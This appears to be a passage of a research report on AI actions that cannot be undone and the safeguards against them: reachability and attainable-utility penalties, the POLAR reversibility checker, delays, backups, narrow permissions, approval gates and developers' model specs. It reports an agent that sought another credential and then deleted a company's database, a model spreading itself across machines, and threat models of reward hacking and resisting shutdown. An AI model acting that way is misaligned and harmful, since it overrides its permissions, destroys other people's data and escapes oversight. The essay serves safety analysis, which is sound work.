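The EU code names four risks that developers must always consider: weapons of the same four types, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Chin explains that the code also lists traits, such as high velocity, cascading effects and harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse, to help developers decide which other risks to include. A worm has all three of these traits, whether or not anybody meant to release it. The code is therefore better suited than SB 53 to accidents that begin with one action, though developers still have to anticipate them.

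OpenAI's criterion would cover both a sudden disaster and a slow one that nobody could repair. It gives less weight to harm that builds up slowly enough for people to respond. A database deletion is almost instant, but it would meet the framework's separate requirement for severe harm only if a great many lives or businesses depended on the data.

Whether a computer worm counts as a catastrophe depends on the threshold. NotPetya did an estimated $10 billion in damage. A similar worm from an AI agent could pass California's financial threshold if enough of the loss was to property, but it would fall far short of OpenAI's. Chin's standard is higher still, at several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order.

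Single-step routes look common for catastrophes that cause a billion dollars in damage. A faulty update or a fast worm could be enough, and neither requires the AI to have a plan. For several million deaths, the clearest candidates are a weapon and a nuclear war, but both depend on people to carry out most of what follows the AI's step. For human extinction, Critch and Tsimerman offer five stories, sorted by whether states, institutions, individuals, an AI or nobody intended to kill. A single step from an AI is not enough in any of them. An AI intends to kill in only one, so extinction may not require that intent.

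Five stories are a small sample, and they may favour long chains of events because they were meant to make extinction imaginable. But the share probably does fall as the threshold rises, because people try harder to stop a disaster as it gets worse, and an accident does not adapt to what they do. One-step pathways therefore probably make up a large share of the ways AI could cause a billion-dollar disaster and a small share of the ways it could cause extinction. A pathogen is the most worrying exception, since it can spread and evolve while people respond.

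### Is a day's work one step?

An agent that runs 2,000 commands in a day takes at least 2,000 steps, but the person who gave the instruction may see only one request and one result. In the demonstration by Air and colleagues, for example, a single instruction was enough for a model to spread through three more machines.

An attack like that belongs with the sustained pathways if we count steps, because the model has to work towards the same aim through a long series of actions, but it takes only one request. Even an agent that cares only about the current episode could carry out the whole attack if its reward arrived before the episode ended.

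AI agents can also do a growing amount of work from one request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded, from evidence published before December 2025, that loss of control would probably require long autonomous operation and complex plans, which AI systems could not yet manage. But it noted that the length of task agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the length more than triples in a year, so a plan that once needed several requests may soon need only one. Finishing a long task is still far from escaping everyone's control, which would also require a model to evade people trying to regain it.

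If one request counted as one step, more of the routes in the table would need only a single step. One instruction could produce an attack on a power company, or weeks of coaching for someone making a weapon. But a year-long takeover would also count as one step if someone had asked for it once, so the share of one-step routes would be almost useless for measuring how far ahead the AI has to plan. Counting requests is more useful for measuring how little a person has to do.

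## What guards against a single harmful step?

People can try to stop each harmful step on a route to catastrophe, however many steps the route takes. Some safeguards change an agent's reward so that it prefers actions people can undo, while others work from outside the agent and don't depend on what it prefers.

### Penalties for lasting change

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that it may be easy to reward an agent for making a widget but hard to penalise every possible side effect. Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty that covers damage nobody thought to list.

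*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, proposes penalizing an agent for actions that make states of the world harder or impossible to reach. If getting from one state to another takes N steps, the second state's reachability from the first is γᴺ, where γ is a number below 1, such as 0.9. If there is no way to get there, its reachability is 0. Each state's loss is how much less reachable it is after the action than if the agent had done nothing at that step. The penalty is the average of these losses over all states, with gains counted as 0.

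Suppose a file can be in its folder, in the trash or gone. In one step, the agent can move it between the folder and the trash, or delete it permanently from either place. If the agent does nothing, the three states have reachabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.9. Moving the file to the trash changes them to 0.9, 1 and 0.9, while deleting it changes them to 0, 0 and 1. The penalties are:

Trash: (0.1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.03

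Delete: (1 + 0.9 + 0) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.63

The method is "stepwise" because it compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, not with a world in which the agent never acted. If it used that world instead, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt could collect the reward and then lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to fall off and break, as it would have if the agent had never acted.

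Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation, from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), asks how well the agent could still pursue other goals. Designers choose some auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Q_i(a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect under that goal if it started with action a. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the penalty as the total change across the goals, compared with doing nothing:

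|Q₁(a) − Q₁(nothing)| + |Q₂(a) − Q₂(nothing)| + …

One natural choice is to divide this by the total value of doing nothing. In the file example, suppose one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the file is in its folder, and another gives 1 for every step it is gone. With a discount factor of 0.9, doing nothing is worth 10 under the first goal and 9 under the second. Moving the file to the trash is worth 9 under both, and deleting it is worth 0 under the first and 10 under the second.

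| Action | Relative reachability penalty | Attainable utility penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the file alone | 0 | 0 |
| Move it to the trash | 0.03 | 1 ÷ 19 ≈ 0.05 |
| Delete it permanently | 0.63 | 11 ÷ 19 ≈ 0.58 |

Both methods penalise deleting the file at least ten times as heavily as moving it to the trash, but they treat gains differently. Deletion slightly improves the agent's position under the second auxiliary goal, and attainable utility preservation adds that gain to the penalty. It would also penalise an agent for giving itself administrator rights, because the agent could then pursue many goals better.

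The 2020 paper by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method in larger environments than the original toy ones. With only one randomly generated auxiliary goal, the agent finished its task and avoided many side effects while using modestly more computation, a result the researchers call rather surprising. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* builds on the method to address a newer problem, overseeing AI systems whose work people can't fully check.

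A myopic agent can respond to either penalty, because the penalty arrives in the same step as the action. Suppose deleting a file gives a reward of 1, and moving it to the trash gives 0.8 because the file still takes up space. Without a penalty, an agent with a discount factor of 0 deletes the file. Subtracting the reachability penalty lowers the reward to 0.37 for deleting the file and 0.77 for moving it to the trash, so the agent moves it to the trash.

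Calculating the penalty still requires looking ahead. If the auxiliary goals in the example counted only the next step, the goal of keeping the file in its folder would lose 1 whether the agent trashed the file or deleted it, so the penalty on that goal would be the same for a recoverable loss and a permanent one. As in MONA, the foresight is in the reward instead of the agent. If the agent learns the auxiliary values itself, part of the system has to plan ahead, which would make it harder to show that the whole system is myopic.

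The calculation also needs a good model of an action's consequences. Just after an agent launches a computer worm, almost every file is unchanged, so the penalty will be large only if the model predicts that the worm will spread.

Harmful disclosures are even harder to guard against with these penalties. A penalty for making states unreachable would, in principle, apply to telling a stranger a secret, because the stranger can't unlearn it. But it would also apply to telling a student the date of a battle, and to every other useful answer. Attainable utility preservation could miss harmful disclosures, because it penalizes changes in what the agent itself can do. Explaining how to make a poison barely changes that, so the penalty could be close to zero.

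### Acting only when there is a way back

Another approach is to stop an agent from acting unless it can return to where it started. In *Leave No Trace* (2017), Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained two policies together, one to do the task and one to put everything back. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) explains that the value the second policy assigns to a situation shows when the first is about to do something irreversible. If that value is too low, the agent abandons the action and resets.

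This check works at any discount factor because it blocks the action no matter how much the agent would gain from it. But the reset policy has to learn what it can't reverse, partly by trying and failing. Those failures are acceptable in a simulation, or in a laboratory where somebody can pick up what a robot drops.

*Learning the Arrow of Time* proposes learning reversibility from the direction in which events normally run. Its model learns a quantity that rises when a change is hard to reverse and stays level, on average, when the change can go either way. The agent receives a penalty for each rise.

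*POLAR*, published in October 2026, applies a reversibility check to language-model agents that use software tools. Before an agent makes a call that would change something, a program searches for a sequence of further calls that would undo the change. If it finds no acceptable sequence, it blocks the call.

The program doesn't work out for itself how to reverse a call. A person describes each tool beforehand, using five possible relations. A tool may have an exact inverse, be reversible under some condition, or be open to compensation at a known loss. It may also use something up for good, or have an effect outside the system. The last two relations score 0. The others score up to 1, depending on how confident the person is and how large the loss would be. For example, a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 give:

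0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81

The program blocks anything below 0.80, so this call would go ahead. With a loss of 0.2, the score would be 0.72 and the program would block the call. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step.

Kang, Cho and colleagues, who built POLAR, tested it with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. None of the models was among the strongest of late 2026. On the airline tasks, POLAR raised the scores of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered those of the two strongest. On the shop's tasks, five of the six models scored worse with POLAR, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. Overall, POLAR helped in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company.

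In the shop, POLAR most often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, because these affect the world outside the shop's database. Customers often want these, which plausibly explains the shop's results. The instructions for describing tools also put handing a customer over to a human agent in the same class as sending an email, so a strict veto would seem to block that too.

Even the airline gains may owe little to the search for ways to undo an action. With one weak model, the researchers removed every relation except exact inverses. No airline tool has an exact inverse, since cancelling and rebooking a flight produces a new reservation number, so this version blocked nearly every change. It improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Weak agents may do better on these tasks when they are stopped from changing reservations. The score also measures finished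 tasks, not prevented harm, so it doesn't show whether the blocked calls would have been harmful.

The researchers did not measure how long it took to describe the tools. A language model can draft a description, but a person must approve it before POLAR uses it. Approving descriptions for the 536 tools in the reversibility registry would be a lot of work, and the low agreement on the registry's middle classes suggests that careful people would make mistakes. If a description leaves out an irreversible effect, POLAR may approve a call it should block. POLAR also never tests the sequence it finds, and ordinary undo commands can fail once someone else has changed the same data.

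### Delays, backups and narrower access

Other safeguards are much older than AI agents and don't require anyone to calculate reversibility.

With delayed deletion, a system hides data immediately and erases it later. Railway's 48-hour delay would have been long enough to save PocketOS's database if it had covered the agent's request. A delay protects data no matter how confident the agent is. It uses some storage, and it gets in the way when somebody has good reason to erase something quickly, such as a file of stolen passwords. It also doesn't help if nobody notices the loss until the delay ends.

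A backup protects data for longer, provided the agent's keys can't delete it. It restores only what existed when somebody made it, so a company that copies its database every night can lose up to a day's work. For an agent that runs continuously, restoring data may not be enough, because the agent may already have acted on a bad record. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers. A system can repair the consequences of a bad record only if it has logged which decisions relied on that record, and few systems keep such logs. No internal mechanism can repair an irreversible effect outside the system.

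Narrow permissions give an agent access only to what its task requires. They limit the damage even when nobody foresees the mistake, which most other safeguards can't do. But somebody has to predict what each task needs. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent gets stuck and may look for another credential, as PocketOS's agent did.

Staged release exposes a few machines or people to something new before everyone else. It would have limited the reach of CrowdStrike's faulty update. AI developers use stages for models too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes keeping models in sealed test environments during research, monitoring them closely during use inside the company, and adding protections against misuse when the public gets access. Each stage takes time and helps only if the fault shows up before the next one begins.

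Two-person authorisation requires two people to approve an action separately, as armed forces do for nuclear weapons and many companies do for large payments. If each person misses 10% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, the pair misses 1%, but it still misses 10% if the second person approves whatever the first has approved. The method takes twice the labour and is far too slow for defending a network against a worm like Slammer, so it suits rare, high-stakes actions.

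| Safeguard | Deletion | Cascade | Worm | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Keeps data recoverable until the delay ends | Leaves time to cancel a command or update | Leaves time to cancel the launch | Can hold a message before it leaves |
| Separate backup | Restores data up to the last copy | Restores erased machines but doesn't stop the spread | Restores cleaned machines but not stolen secrets | Nothing |
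| Narrow permissions | Limit what the agent can delete | Limit which systems it can affect | Limit where the code can run and spread | Keep the agent from reading secrets, but not from repeating what it already knows |
| Staged release | A small first batch limits the loss | Limits the first round of failures | Little, since one machine can be enough | Limits the first audience, but any member can pass the information on |
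| Two-person authorisation | Can stop the command | Can stop the release | Can stop the launch | Can stop publication |

Almost every entry in the last column applies only before the disclosure. Afterwards, a backup doesn't help and the message can't be cancelled. As a separate repair, people can sometimes make the information less useful by revoking a stolen key or replacing a weak encryption method, but nothing similar works for a recipe.

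A language model can also disclose things it learned in training. File permissions can't prevent this, so the safeguard has to work on the answer itself. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a change in training that the company introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. In its example, someone asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person may be planning a celebration or building explosives, and the question alone doesn't show which. The older method trained the model to refuse requests that looked harmful. The newer method rewards it for answers that are as helpful as they can be while remaining safe.

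OpenAI reports that this made the model both safer and more helpful, especially on questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. The approach seems sensible for most such questions, but it depends on recognising which details are dangerous. A cautious, general answer might contain the one fact an expert lacks.

### Do people read what they approve?

An approval gate can stop any of these actions if the reviewer pays attention. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". OpenAI offers no data for this, but there is some from other fields.

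In a 2006 review of hospital prescribing systems, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, because the systems raised many unimportant alerts. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed fifty alerts may well dismiss the next without reading it.

The design of a warning seems to matter too. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but about a third of Firefox's. The browsers' users and settings also differed, so the wording and layout may not explain the whole gap.

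The evidence on AI agents is more ambiguous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Rather than growing fatigued, they seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise edits to a saved file, but it doesn't work for an irreversible action because the interruption comes too late.

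If attention is limited, a gate that asks less often can prevent more harm. Suppose a person who sees 200 requests a day catches 30% of the harmful ones, while a person who sees five a day catches 90%. A gate that sends every action for approval then stops 30% of harmful actions. A gate that sends only the riskiest, and wrongly lets through a fifth of the harmful ones, stops:

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how quickly attention falls as agents ask more often. Still, they show why a gate's accuracy matters. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, a perfect gate would ask about one call in 125. The rule that Waghmare and Sufi replayed would have interrupted most ordinary runs, because it had to allow for what a call might do.

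Software can also misread consent. One version of POLAR asks the user before an irreversible call, unless it finds words such as "ok" or "please" in the user's last three messages. It could therefore treat "please change my flight" as consent before the customer learns that the change is permanent. The researchers say they haven't validated this test.

Machines can also do more of the checking. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents, called dots, that work across a person's apps. Users can set their own rules for what a dot may do, and a separate check runs before it acts. Fatigue doesn't affect an automatic check, but the check may make the same misinterpretations as the agent, especially if it uses a similar model. The gate in the false-accusation study reduced this problem by requiring the agent to cite evidence.

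### What developers ask of their models

Developers also train models to be careful with irreversible actions. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec tells models to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to prefer approaches that are easy to reverse. Before an irreversible step, a model should consider backing up the current state, doing a trial run and recording how to reverse its changes. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails. The model should offer to archive them instead and show the user which newsletters it plans to cancel.

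In that version, the section on side effects was a root-level rule, which neither users nor developers could override. OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026 that moved the section to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

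There is a good case for the lower level when the data belongs to the user, since people have to be able to delete their own files. The case is weaker when the action affects somebody else. The deletion of PocketOS's database also hurt rental companies and their customers, who had no say in the risk. OpenAI's remaining root-level rules may cover the most serious cases of this kind, but probably not a lost set of bookings.

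A rule that stays at root level requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless somebody explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This addresses the common error of mistaking a live system for a test copy. Mowshowitz also notes new guidance that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. For instance, an agent that can't delete something with its own key presumably shouldn't look for another key.

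OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The PocketOS agent was in such a situation when it deleted the volume. It is an open question whether training on broad values produces good judgement more reliably than training on detailed rules.

Anthropic takes a similar position in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. The version published in January 2026 asks Claude to take special care with potentially destructive actions when it works on its own, because the moment before such an action is usually when pausing for human confirmation is most worth the delay. It also includes how reversible a harm would be among the factors Claude should weigh. Since pauses can hold up long tasks, it asks Claude to look for ways to keep working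 in the meantime, such as making choices that people can reverse later.

Neither document guarantees what a model will do. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. OpenAI says its models in public use "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. That sentence appeared in 2025, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes it from the new version. PocketOS's agent, which ran on a Claude model, deleted the database three months after Anthropic published its advice about destructive actions.

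### Which harms do myopia and these safeguards cover?

Myopia and safeguards on individual steps mostly address different harms, so one is a poor substitute for the other.

| Harm | Does myopia help? | Do safeguards on the step help? |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering power or resisting shutdown for later reward | Yes, it removes the motive | Partly, though each step may look harmless |
| Reward hacking over several steps | Yes, if approval doesn't depend on results | Partly |
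| Mistaken deletion | No | Yes, before and often after |
| Faulty command to connected systems | No | Yes, mainly before it spreads |
| Release of a worm | No | Yes before the launch, much less after |
| Disclosure that a check recognises as dangerous | No | Yes, but only before |
| Disclosure that looks like ordinary work | No | Rarely |
| Slight harm repeated across millions of users | No | Rarely |
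| Harm that the people in charge want | No | Rarely |

The "no" entries for myopia assume that the harm doesn't lower the agent's reward within its short window.

Safeguards on the step work poorly in the last three rows, for different reasons. A check that blocked a specialist's request for one missing fact would also refuse honest researchers who ask the same question. It would help if companies gave such answers only to people whose identity and purpose they had verified, but this would not work for openly available models.

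An assistant that makes its users slightly more anxious with each message passes every check on a single step, because no single message does much harm. Detecting the harm requires measuring anxiety across many users over months. Developers could then retrain the assistant, and the harm might still be reversible for many of those users.

If the people in charge want the harm, they can use their control of the safeguards to allow it. An officer who has ordered a cyberattack will approve the command that starts it, and can widen the agent's permissions if they are too narrow. Two-person authorisation helps only if the second person is free and willing to refuse.
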